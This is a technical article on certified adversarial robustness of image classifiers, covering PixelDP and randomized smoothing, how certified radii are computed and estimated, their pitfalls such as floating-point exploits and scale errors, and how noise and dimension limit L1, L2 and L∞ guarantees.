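Other recent designs differ in where they add noise. *DiPSeN* (2021) puts a PixelDP-style Gaussian layer after the first hidden layer of models that several parties train jointly. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) adds random internal branches to a network with constrained sensitivity, but it also adds Gaussian noise to the input. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), despite its name, adds noise to the input, and its certificate limits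 how far the network's internal representation of the image can change direction. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) adds noise internally, in the space of codes from which an image generator works. Its certified radius is a distance between codes, so it does not limit how many pixel values an attacker may change, or by how much.

SPLITZ improves on input noise for L2 robustness, but neither SPLITZ nor the orthogonal encoders come with L1 results. The strongest L1 certificates reported in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* come from smoothing the input, both with the paper's own method and with earlier methods based on uniform noise.

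## How is a certificate computed, and what does it promise?

The radius formula requires the exact average scores, which nobody can calculate for a large network because the layers after the noise are too complicated to average over analytically. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore estimate the averages from repeated runs and shrink the radius to allow for estimation error.

### From noisy runs to a radius

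For one input and a network with K labels, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network n times with fresh noise each time, and average the n scores of each label.
2. Calculate how far an estimated average may lie from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any random quantity between 0 and 1, gives the margin m = √(ln(2K/(1 − η)) / 2n), where η is the desired confidence.
3. Subtract m from the top label's average and add m to the highest average among its rivals.
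4. Put these two bounds into the robustness condition in place of pA and pB, and solve for the largest L that satisfies it.

The factor 2K is needed because each of the K labels has a lower and an upper bound, and any of these bounds could fail. Giving each bound an equal share of the permitted error makes them all hold together with probability at least η, whichever label scores highest.

For Laplace noise the last step has a closed form:

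r = (b / 2Δ) · ln((estimate of pA − m) / (estimate of pB + m)).

If the lower bound is not above the upper bound, the input gets no certificate. Take the running example (b = 0.1, Δ = 1) with ten labels and 95% confidence, and suppose the estimates come out at exactly 0.9 and 0.05:

| Runs | Margin | Top label's average is at least | Any rival's average is at most | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
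| 25 | 0.346 | 0.554 | 0.396 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.727 | 0.223 | 0.059 |
| 300 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.845 | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.883 | 0.067 | 0.129 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.895 | 0.055 | 0.139 |
| Exact averages | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.145 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. At 300 runs, the margin lowers the top label's score by a ninth but triples the runner-up's. Because the radius depends on the ratio of the two scores, the change in the runner-up's score accounts for about 90% of the lost radius. Adding labels or raising the confidence has a much smaller effect, because both appear inside a logarithm in the margin's formula. With 300 runs, going from 10 labels to 1,000 reduces the radius from 0.084 to 0.072. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% instead reduces it to 0.073.

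With Gaussian noise, the last step is a search for the best combination of ε and δ. For a given amount of noise and a given ε, a larger δ allows a larger L but requires a wider gap between the scores. The Gaussian noise formula holds only up to ε = 1, which limits the radius to 0.57σ/Δ even for a label with an average score of exactly 1, while the Laplace formula has no such limit.

### Votes instead of scores

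Counting only each run's top label, instead of averaging its scores, can change the radius a great deal. Suppose every run on an image gives the top label 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3. The averages are then the same as these scores, and the radius is only 0.035 however many runs there are. If only top labels are counted, the top label gets every count and the runner-up gets none.

Votes also allow a tighter bound, because the Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities of a count of successes, whereas Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every possible distribution of scores. For 300 unanimous votes, with the same ten labels and 95% confidence, the interval puts the top label's share at 0.980 or more and any rival's at 0.020 or less. The resulting radius is 0.195, more than five times the figure from the scores. For 270 votes against 15, the voting equivalent of the running example,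 the radius is about 0.11 instead of 0.084.

Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius, because another class may have a small true share of the vote that the sample missed. In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of unanimous votes adds about 0.115 to the radius.

Lecuyer and colleagues found that voting raised certified accuracy but that the voting networks did slightly worse against actual attacks, so a larger certificate does not always mean a more robust classifier.

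AIJack also uses Clopper–Pearson bounds, one for the top label and one for the runner-up. At the default setting, each bound may fail up to 5% of the time, so the pair may fail up to 10% of the time. The procedure above, which splits a total error of 5% over ten labels, would allow each bound to fail only 0.25% of the time. Users who want a 95% guarantee have to tighten the setting.

### What the 95% refers to

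The probability is over the noise drawn during certification. An unlucky set of runs can overstate the top label's lead, and then the radius may be too large. At 95% confidence, a test set of 1,000 images could contain up to 50 such errors on average, though the real number is usually much lower because Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the now-usual 100,000 runs per image and a failure probability of 0.001, which allows up to one error in 1,000 images on average.

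The PixelDP paper applies this guarantee to the label that the classifier picks from its estimated averages. Its proof treats the estimates as if they obeyed the DP inequality, but only the true averages do. The classifier makes new estimates for an altered image, and if two labels are nearly tied, it may pick the wrong one. The certificate therefore covers the label with the highest true average on the altered image. A deployed system also needs enough runs to find that label, or a rule for declining to answer when the top two averages are close.

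Lecuyer and colleagues note that an attacker can make a fragile prediction more likely to pass the robustness check by submitting the same altered input many times or by gaining control of the random number generator. If the check wrongly passes an input 5% of the time, 14 submissions give the attacker a better than even chance of at least one pass. At 0.1%, it takes 693 submissions. Raising the confidence level helps against repeated submissions, though not against an attacker who controls the noise, and it shrinks the radius only slightly. With 10,000 runs in the running example, cutting the failure probability from 5% to one in a million lowers the radius from 0.129 to 0.120.

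### The cost of a certificate

One noisy run of PixelDP's CIFAR-10 network took 0.01 seconds, 10 took 0.02, 100 took 0.13 and 1,000 took 1.23. Ten runs took only twice as long as one because a graphics processor can handle them together. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certifying a prediction properly typically needed about 300 runs, which took 0.42 seconds, or 42 times as long as a single run. Finding only the top label needed about 25 runs and took three times as long as a single run.

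The number of runs an image needs depends on the gap between the average scores of its top two labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, 17 runs are enough to separate averages of 0.9 and 0.05 among ten labels at 95% confidence. If the gap is only 0.1, about 1,200 runs are needed.

The amount of computation needed depends on how the classifier is used. Applications that act only on certified predictions and pass the rest to a person need a certificate for every input. In a CIFAR-10 test of this approach, Lecuyer and colleagues accepted only predictions with a certified L2 radius of at least 0.05. More than 60% of the images passed, and the network classified 93.9% of those correctly. Under L2 attacks of size up to 1.1, the accepted predictions were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those of a leading adversarially trained network, which had to classify every image. Applications that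 must classify every input can use the faster 25-run prediction in service, after certified accuracy has been measured once on a test set.

### The factor of √2

PixelDP uses σ for both the standard deviation and the scale b of Laplace noise, which can cause an error in the last step of the procedure. A programmer who stores the standard deviation as σ and uses it in place of b when computing the radius gets a radius √2 times too large. In the example with 300 runs, the radius becomes 0.118 instead of 0.084.

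A small classifier shows that such an inflated radius can be false. Its input is a single number, and each noisy run votes for label A if the noisy input is below 0.161, for C if it is between 0.161 and 0.230, and for B if it is above 0.230. With Laplace noise of scale 0.1 and an input of 0, the vote shares are 0.9 for A and 0.05 each for B and C, as in the running example. When the input is 0.2, A's share falls to 0.338 and B's rises to 0.369. The label therefore changes at a distance of 0.2, which is inside the inflated radius of 0.204 that the exact shares at 0 would give.

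AIJack avoids this error by passing ΔL/ε to a sampler whose parameter is the scale, as its radius formula requires. The opposite error, passing √2 · ΔL/ε to such a sampler, adds more noise than intended and makes AIJack's formula understate the radius. This lowers accuracy, but the certificate remains valid. Gaussian noise doesn't have this problem because σ is the standard deviation in both the formula and the sampler. The PixelDP paper alone is not enough to determine which convention was used for its published Laplace curves.

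### Can a calculation replace the noisy runs?

Certification with 100,000 runs is slow. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that it took 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and about two minutes per ImageNet image on a data-centre processor. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, one CIFAR-10 image took more than 11 minutes, even with a compact network. The paper proposes Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), which replaces the noisy runs with one clean run and a calculation. LBS cut the times on the data-centre processor to 0.7 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds for ImageNet, and the time on the Raspberry Pi to 1.4 seconds.

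The reported certified accuracy of LBS is also far higher than that of earlier methods. On CIFAR-10 with Laplace noise, it is 84.3% at an L1 radius of 0.5, using a network trained without noise. In the same comparison, PixelDP's certificate reached 55.7% and the best earlier method, which uses uniform noise, reached 69.8%, but both needed noise during training. At a radius of 3.0 the gap is wider, with 76.1% for LBS, 6.4% for PixelDP and 29.2% for uniform noise.

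LBS starts from the clean image and assumes that the output of the layers before the last one changes linearly with the noise. This lets it calculate the mean and covariance of the network's raw scores, to which it adds some uncertainty about the last layer's weights. It treats the scores as normally distributed and replaces the resulting distribution of label probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that add up to 1. It then draws 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the predicted label has the highest probability, computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound from the count, and puts that bound into an ordinary radius formula.

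The confidence bound therefore covers only the error from drawing a limited number of lists, not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the real network's outputs under noise. More draws bring the estimate closer to the Dirichlet distribution's answer, even if that answer is wrong for the real network.

The paper's theorem about approximation error does not close this gap. It compares the Dirichlet distribution with the one calculated from normally distributed raw scores, and does not cover the straight-line assumption. Its bound holds only when the raw scores vary little and contains a constant that the method never computes, and the method does not use the bound to calculate the radius. The proof also assumes a Dirichlet distribution that matches every mean and covariance, which is impossible in general because a single number determines all the covariances once the means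 are fixed.

Results in the same paper suggest that the error is very large. With Gaussian noise and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0 was 8.4% with direct sampling and 85.4% with LBS. An image counts at radius 0 if the correct label provably wins more than half of the noisy runs, and 100,000 runs can detect a majority as small as about 50.5%. So for at least 77% of the images, LBS certified a majority that direct sampling did not detect. The L1 results show the same pattern. Without noise training, the two Laplace methods that sample directly certified 10.6% and 12.8% of images at radius 0.5.

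The 84.3% is an estimate from a model of the network, and it is not comparable with certified accuracy in the usual sense. Nor is it a certificate for the label that LBS itself returns, because the smoothing theorems apply to one fixed function averaged over noise, while LBS builds a new approximation around every input. Nothing in the argument limits how far that approximation can shift when the input changes. The paper says that its theory covers only Gaussian noise, and lists other noise distributions as future work.

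One safer way to save time is a 2024 method by Voráček that uses better confidence bounds on real noisy runs. In the LBS paper's comparison on noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks, it cut the standard procedure's time per image from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 and lowered certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 from 41.4% to 40.9%.

### Rounding errors

The proofs treat pixel values and noise as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds every sum to a limited number of binary digits. As a result, some results are possible for 0.82 plus noise but impossible for 0 plus noise. Pure DP requires every outcome that is possible for one input to be possible for its neighbours, and it limits the ratio between the two probabilities. After rounding, there may be no finite ε that satisfies this requirement.

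Voráček and Hein used rounding error to produce a false certificate. Their classifier takes a number, subtracts 210/255 (about 0.82), adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the original number and 0 otherwise. With Gaussian noise added to an input of 210/255, it returned 1 in nearly all of 100,000 runs, and the standard formula gave a certified radius of 1.26. With noise added to an input of 0, it returned 1 in 46% of runs, so the majority label there is 0. The certificate is false because 0 lies within the certified radius of 210/255 but has a different label. The distance between the two inputs is about 0.82 in both L1 and L2, since each input is a single number.

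The trick also works on images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups of classes. On 1,000 test images, its certified accuracy is 100% at an L2 radius of 3, even though each of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use such a classifier on a leaked test set and an ordinary network everywhere else, much as car makers detected emissions tests during the diesel scandal.

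Both constructions are deliberate. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between standard certificates and ones that account for rounding. They still recommend a sound procedure, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a certificate is valid, and a supplier may have a motive to cheat a regulator. Their procedure assumes only a source of fair coin flips, and it runs at essentially the same speed as the standard one for inputs such as images, whose values come in fixed steps.

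Researchers in differential privacy encountered this problem earlier with Laplace noise. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that the lowest digits of a noisy result can reveal information that the Laplace mechanism should hide. Others have since designed mechanisms that account for rounding, and the open-source library OpenDP includes such mechanisms.

A simpler way to break the assumptions is to use a network that keeps memory between runs, since the runs have to be independent. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards, which would pass certification as a perfectly stable classifier.

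### A certificate is not a security guarantee

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may give more "security theater" than security. They worry about what users will infer from words such as "certified" and "guaranteed", but they do not dispute the mathematics.

An adversarial example can itself have a certificate, because the procedure measures stability around whatever image it receives, and an image that an attacker has already altered may lie well inside the region of the wrong label. A certificate also doesn't show that a label is correct. For example, a useless classifier that gives the same label an average score of 0.75 on every image would certify all of them.

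If a received image has a certified radius of 0.145 and an attacker changed the original by less than that in L1, the classifier gives the original the same label, so the attack did not change the prediction. A certified adversarial example must therefore be at least its certified radius away from the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays the same when the attacker's budget is known to be within the certified radius. In practice, a defender rarely knows the budget.

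The attacker may also choose a change that the L1 norm measures badly. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of an image equally, an L1 radius of 0.145 guarantees protection only up to about 0.00005 per value, about a hundredth of a brightness step. Rotations and shifts can fall far outside the radius. If neighbouring values differ by 0.05 on average, moving the whole image by one pixel is an L1 change of about 150, a thousand times the radius. Cullen and colleagues suggest designing certificates for the specific threat, such as certificates based on edit distance for text or other sequences, and combining several certificates to cover more kinds of change.

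They also warn that publishing a certificate can help an attacker, who learns how large a region to skip when searching for an adversarial example. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction has little downside when a system uses certificates internally to decide which predictions to refer to a person.

Cullen and colleagues also complain that researchers seldom compare how much time and memory different kinds of certificate need, although the differences matter to a buyer. Randomized smoothing needs many runs, but it can spread them over any number of processors and needs only enough memory to hold the model. Methods that track intervals of possible values through the network typically need a single pass, but that pass is slow and takes a lot of memory. An annual competition compares the interval methods under shared conditions but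 leaves out smoothing. They also object that most tests use the same few image collections, and that a radius of 2 is hard to interpret for users who don't know how far apart the images in their own data are. Certification code is mostly still at the research stage. Cullen and colleagues recommend OpenDP's process of checking both code and proofs as a model. Such a process should catch defects like the unclear σ in PixelDP and the loose default in AIJack.

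Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but expect that users who believe a model is certified may neglect other safeguards. The second is that researchers write for specialists, and products can come later. They answer that specialists also need clear limits, and that non-specialists will read the same claims. Both answers are predictions about how people behave, and the paper offers no study of users of certified models to support them. It does point to research on differential privacy, where observational studies have begun to examine how explanations of a guarantee affect people's confidence in it.

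## How do noise scale and dimension affect the guarantee and the accuracy?

In PixelDP's formula for Laplace noise, r = (b/2Δ) · ln(pA/pB), the certified L1 radius r is proportional to the noise scale b for fixed scores pA and pB. But more noise makes an image harder to classify, which lowers pA and raises pB. The number of values in the image does not appear in the formula, although the total amount of noise grows with it.

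### The radius at fixed scores

If the scores in the running example stayed at 0.9 and 0.05 while b doubled to 0.2, the radius would double from 0.145 to 0.289, whatever the size of the image.

The guarantee doesn't depend on image size because values the attacker leaves alone have the same noisy distribution as before, however many there are, so only the altered values can shift the probabilities. The exact L1 radius is also independent of image size for a broad class of noise applied independently to each value. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derived this radius and showed that it depends only on the label's probability and the distribution of the noise on a single value.

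In practice the scores get worse as b grows, but they can worsen considerably before the radius shrinks. In the example, the radius is still 0.145 if b doubles and the scores change to 0.81 and 0.19, or if b quadruples and they change to 0.66 and 0.32. More noise therefore enlarges the radius for images that the network still classifies confidently, and shrinks or removes it for the rest.

In a small example, the input is a single number, and each noisy run votes for label A if the noisy number lies between −1 and 1, and for B otherwise. At an input of 0 with exact vote shares, the radius is 0.50 for b = 0.1, 0.46 for b = 0.5 and 0.27 for b = 1. At b = 1.5, more than half the runs land outside the interval, and the prediction changes to B. More noise therefore shrinks the radius for A until the prediction changes. With a limited number of runs, more noise at first increases the radius that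 can be certified, since 300 unanimous votes at b = 0.1 certify a radius of only 0.195.

### What the noise cost in PixelDP's tests

Lecuyer and colleagues tested Laplace and Gaussian noise against L1 changes on CIFAR-10, in results published in 2019. At a construction attack bound of L = 0.1, the Laplace network did better on every measure:

| CIFAR-10, L1, L = 0.1 | Laplace | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
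| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Largest certified radius | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.19 | 73% | 65.4% |

At L = 0.3 the order reversed, and the Gaussian network's certified accuracy was consistently 1.5 percentage points higher.

The Laplace lead in the table at L = 0.1 is uncertain. If the published curve used the noise's standard deviation instead of b in the formula, the correct value for the largest Laplace radius would be about 0.16, below the Gaussian one. The Gaussian network built with L = 0.1 probably didn't use the settings of the paper's main accuracy tests (ε = 1 and δ = 0.05), because the Gaussian formula can certify a radius of at most about 0.14 at those settings.

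The paper's fullest record of what noise does to accuracy comes from networks built for L2 changes. They used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 times L, which ranges from 0.08 to 2.5 in the table below. The figures are accuracies on unaltered images:

| Noise level | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
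| L = 0.03 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.4% | not tested |
| L = 0.1 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| L = 0.3 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| L = 1.0 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. At L = 0.3, accuracy fell by one percentage point on MNIST (handwritten digits) and by 34 points on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). At L = 1.0, the MNIST network was close to guessing among ten digits. The paper's text gives 37.7% for CIFAR-10 at L = 1.0, but its table lists that figure for ImageNet.

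Certified accuracy followed the trade-off described above. On CIFAR-10, the network with the least noise (L = 0.03) had the highest certified accuracy up to an L2 radius of 0.03. The L = 0.1 network led from there to 0.14, and the L = 0.3 network led beyond that. The radius of 0.14 is almost exactly the largest that the Gaussian formula can certify for L = 0.1, even if the network is perfectly confident. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 59% at a radius of 0.09 with L = 0.1, and 40% at a radius of 0.2 with L = 0.3. No single noise level is best at every radius, so a designer has to decide which size of attack matters before training the network.

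The same networks withstood actual attacks far larger than their certificates covered. On ImageNet, under attacks of L2 size 0.5, the L = 0.1 network had an accuracy above 60%, compared with 11% for the undefended one. At size 1.5, accuracy was 0% for the undefended network, 30% for the L = 0.1 network and more than 39% for the L = 0.3 network. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP roughly matched the leading adversarially trained network of the time up to an attack size of about 1.2. On SVHN at size 0.5, PixelDP kept an accuracy of 55%, while a certified defence based on robust optimization fell below 20%. That defence used a much smaller network, because it could not yet handle a ResNet, and it was designed for L∞ attacks.

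### How a network sees through thousands of noisy values

Independent Laplace noise of scale b on m values has an expected L1 length of mb, because each draw has an average absolute size of b. Its root-mean-square L2 length is b√(2m). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, these lengths are 307 and 7.84 at b = 0.1. The expected L1 length is about 2,100 times the certified L1 radius of 0.145. An ImageNet photograph at the resolution PixelDP used has 268,203 values, so the same noise has an expected L1 length of about 26,800, but the radius at the same scores is still 0.145.

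A network can still classify such an image because noise averages out. The noise on a single colour value has a standard deviation of 0.141, or 36 brightness steps, which hides most of the value's information. Averaging m values divides this standard deviation by √m, so it falls to 2.6 steps over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in three colours and to 0.65 over the whole image. If an object is 25 steps brighter than its background across such a patch, the difference is almost ten times the noise in the patch's average. Convolutional layers compute weighted sums over neighbouring values, and training on noisy images favours weights that pool many of them. Fine texture and small details cover too few values for the noise to average out enough, which is probably why photographs lose more accuracy than large, plain digits.

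Pooling also makes the exact shape of the noise unimportant for accuracy, because a sum of many independent draws is close to normally distributed whatever shape they come from. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise of several shapes, from a family that includes Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise. At a fixed standard deviation, the shape had almost no effect on accuracy.

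The region the classifier assigns to each label needs to extend far in most directions, so that noisy copies of an image stay inside it. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a toy case in which the region for one label is a ball. The length of the noise grows with √m, so as dimensions are added, more noisy copies land outside the ball, and the largest radius that any amount of Gaussian noise can certify falls. If a CIFAR-10 label occupied only a ball of L2 radius 1 around an image, noise of length 7.84 would push practically every copy out of it.

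Larger images can sometimes tolerate more noise. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) reports an argument for this from a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter on Gaussian noise. Suppose a picture has twice the width and height, so that four pixels show what one showed before. Averaging the four pixels halves the noise, so the network could tolerate twice the noise scale b, and its L1 radius would double. But the same visible alteration now covers four times as many pixels, so its L1 size is four times as large and its L2 size twice as large. The L1 guarantee therefore covers half as much visible change as before, while the L2 guarantee covers the same amount.

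Measured L1 radii did not grow much with image size. Yang and colleagues used Laplace noise and a tighter formula than PixelDP's. They report certified accuracies of 61% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 2.0, the accuracies were 16% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on ImageNet. They describe the achievable radii as of the same order on the two datasets, although an ImageNet photograph has dozens of times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

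### From L1 to L2 and L∞

For a given L2 or L∞ size, a change has its largest L1 size when every value changes equally. An L1 radius of r for an image with n values therefore guarantees an L2 radius of r/√n and an L∞ radius of r/n, and the certificate on its own implies nothing larger. The radius of 0.145 converts as follows:

| | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet (268,203 values) |
|---|---|---|
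| L1 radius | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Guaranteed L2 radius | 0.0026 | 0.00028 |
| Guaranteed L∞ radius | 0.000047 | 0.0000005 |
| L∞ radius in brightness steps | 0.012 | 0.00014 |

Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps, so an L∞ guarantee of a hundredth of a step doesn't cover any change an attacker could save in one. Covering a one-step change to every CIFAR-10 value would require an L1 radius of 12.05. With a top score of 0.9 and a runner-up score of 0.05, that radius requires b = 8.3, and the noise added to each value would have a standard deviation almost 12 times the full range from black to white. If b stayed at 0.1, the top score would have to be e^241 times the runner-up's.

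A designer can also set PixelDP's noise directly for L∞ attacks, but with Laplace noise on the image the radius is still r/n. An L∞ change of 1 can change the image by n in L1, so the sensitivity is n. For noise after a layer, the exact sensitivity is hard to compute, and Lecuyer and colleagues used crude upper bounds that reduce the guarantee further.

The PixelDP paper reports that its L∞ certificates were much weaker than those of other methods. A robust-optimization defence had certified 91.6% of MNIST digits at an L∞ radius of 0.1. Because MNIST images have 784 values, a PixelDP network would need an L2 radius of 2.8 (0.1 × √784) to match that result, or an L1 radius of 78.4 (0.1 × 784). The best PixelDP network reported reached the same certified accuracy at an L2 radius of only 0.19.

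Actual L∞ attacks also showed this weakness, though less drastically. On CIFAR-10, attacks of size 0.01 (about two and a half brightness steps) reduced PixelDP's accuracy to 69%, eight points below that of the network adversarially trained against such attacks. At size 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy fell to zero and the other network's to 22%. On SVHN, PixelDP was slightly more accurate than the robust-optimization defence at 0.015 (58.8% against 57.1%) but less accurate at 0.03 (22.8% against 32.7%).

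### Why the dimension matters for L∞ and not for L1

The conversion is wasteful, but even an ideal proof could guarantee little against L∞ attacks at this noise level. Kumar and colleagues show this with a classifier that adds up all the noisy values. In the running example, it outputs label A if the total is below one threshold and B if it is above a higher one, with the thresholds set so that it outputs A in 90% of runs and B in 5%. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of 0.141 × √3,072 = 7.84. An attacker who raises every value by s raises the total by 3,072s. The two labels become equally likely once the total has risen by 11.5, which takes a shift of only 0.0037 per value, just under one brightness step.

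Any certificate that uses only the two scores and the noise distribution must also hold for this classifier, so it cannot guarantee an L∞ radius larger than 0.0037 here. That limit is still 79 times the radius of 0.000047 from the L1 conversion. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would reach the limit, according to a formula that Kumar and colleagues quote for converting the Gaussian L2 certificate to L∞.

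Pooling helps the attacker as well as the classifier, because the random noise in a sum of d values grows with √d, while a deliberate shift in one direction grows with d. The L1 certificate still holds because the attack has an L1 size of 11.5, far outside the certified 0.145.

An attacker could instead concentrate on a classifier that depends on a single value, and change that value by about as much as its noise. Write σ for the standard deviation of the noise on each value. Leaving out constant factors, the two attacks have these sizes:

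| Norm | One value changes by about σ | All d values change by about σ/√d |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | σ | σ√d |
| L2 | σ | σ |
| L∞ | σ | σ/√d |

The attack that needs the smaller change to the image sets the limit. An attack that spreads the change over all d values needs a change with a p-norm of about σ · d^(1/p − 1/2). When p is above 2, the exponent is negative, so the required change shrinks as images grow. At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the required change does not depend on d. For L1 the exponent is positive, and an attack on a single value needs a smaller change, whose size does not depend on d.

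Yang and colleagues prove a limit of the same form for any smoothing noise, even noise whose distribution varies from input to input. The radius can be at most of order

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the certificate may use only the probability of the correct label under the noise. Second, for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some classifier must still be able to distinguish their noisy versions. Without the second condition, a classifier that returns the same label for every input could get unlimited radii from unlimited noise. The theorem also applies to a confidence only moderately above one half, and it leaves its constants unspecified, so it shows how the limit scales but doesn't give a number for a particular image size.

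Yang and colleagues call the second condition very mild. That is fair for L∞, where two unrelated photographs will often be close to 1 apart, but the condition is demanding for L1. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.2 per value on average are 614 apart in L1, while inputs 1 apart may differ in a single colour value, and a classifier doesn't need to tell such inputs apart. If only inputs at a distance D have to stay distinguishable, rescaling the theorem multiplies the limit by D. The theorem therefore rules out much less for L1 than "order 1" suggests, and it does not conflict with the finding that Laplace noise certifies 14% of ImageNet images at a radius of 4.0.

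Other limits from the same period provide little information about L1. Kumar and colleagues describe their bounds for general independent noise as too weak to be informative when p is below 2. For uniform noise between −b and b on each value, their bound is 2b/d^(1 − 1/p), which for L1 is 2b in any dimension. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* gives lower bounds on the noise needed for norms from L2 upwards. Gaussian noise comes within a factor of order √(log d) of those bounds for L2 and L∞, so a different noise distribution would not make L∞ certificates much stronger under that paper's definition of robustness.

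### Later limits and ways around them

A 2021 limit by Wu and colleagues on the certified L2 radius shrinks with dimension only if the total length of the noise has to stay fixed as images grow. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) states the limit as 5/√d times a quantile of the noise's total L2 length. When the noise per value is fixed, that length grows with √d, which cancels the 1/√d factor. At a standard deviation of 0.141 per value, the limit is about 0.7 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

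*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows, for Gaussian noise, that letting the noise scale vary from input to input adds a separate dimension penalty. In high dimension, the scale can be estimated almost exactly from the length of the noise vector. For 3,072 values, that length varies by only about 1.3% between draws, so an observer could reliably distinguish two scales that differ by 5%. If two neighbouring images receive different scales, their noisy versions are easy to tell apart, and the certificate has to account for this. PixelDP avoids the problem by using the same scale b for every input.

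Methods that collect more information about the network may avoid the limits on score-based certificates. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure the label's probability under a second noise distribution. They prove that under mild assumptions this can certify an L2 radius of order √d, which grows with image size. An earlier method that computes many statistics of the network's outputs also enlarged the radius, but Yang and colleagues report that it takes 100 times as much computation as the standard procedure.

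Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the limits come from the certificates, not from smoothing itself. A certificate based on one noise distribution has to assume the worst classifier consistent with the single probability measured under that noise. They prove that measurements under enough different noise distributions can approximate the smoothed classifier's true L2 robustness as closely as desired, without changing its predictions or accuracy. In general, the number of distributions the proof requires grows exponentially with the dimension, which is infeasible for images, though prior knowledge of the decision boundary can greatly reduce it.

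They also checked whether real networks leave such room. They took CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise from a ball and made the ball slightly larger. The probability of the correct label rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. Their theory implies that the standard L2 certificate is too small for these images, because it is computed for a worst case in which extra noise always lowers that probability.

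## How loose is PixelDP's L1 bound?

In the running example (b = 0.1, pA = 0.9, pB = 0.05, sensitivity 1), PixelDP's proof certifies an L1 radius of 0.145. The three-label threshold classifier that exposed the √2 error has the same noise and scores, and its top two labels tie at a distance of 0.196. So no proof that uses only the two scores and the noise distribution can certify more than 0.196. A certificate that reaches this limit is called tight, and PixelDP's L1 certificate reaches 74% of it here.

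Tightness is a property of the proof, and a real network with these scores may still keep its label far beyond 0.196.

### Tighter proofs for Gaussian noise

The first improvements on PixelDP were for Gaussian noise and L2 changes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Chen and colleagues replaced (ε, δ)-DP with Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It uses the ratio of a noisy image's likelihood under the altered input to its likelihood under the original. For order k, the divergence is the logarithm of the average of the ratio's k-th power, divided by k − 1. An L2 change of size r under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ produces a divergence of exactly kr²/(2σ²). The top two labels can tie only if the divergence reaches a minimum that depends on their original scores. Any r that keeps the divergence below that minimum is safe,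 and the certifier can pick the k that gives the largest r.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then found the tight radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019):

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. They gave the method a new name, randomized smoothing, because their analysis does not involve differential privacy. It uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. Suppose someone has to choose a set of noisy images that has probability 0.9 under the original input and the lowest possible probability under the altered one. The lemma says to fill the set with the images whose likelihood ratio is smallest. A classifier that assigns exactly this set to the top label loses the most from the change, so its loss is the worst case.

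With scores of 0.9 and 0.05, the three approaches give these L2 radii, by calculation:

| Proof for Gaussian noise | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| PixelDP, with the best ε and δ | 0.48σ |
| Rényi divergence, with the best order | 1.25σ |
| Neyman–Pearson (tight) | 1.46σ |

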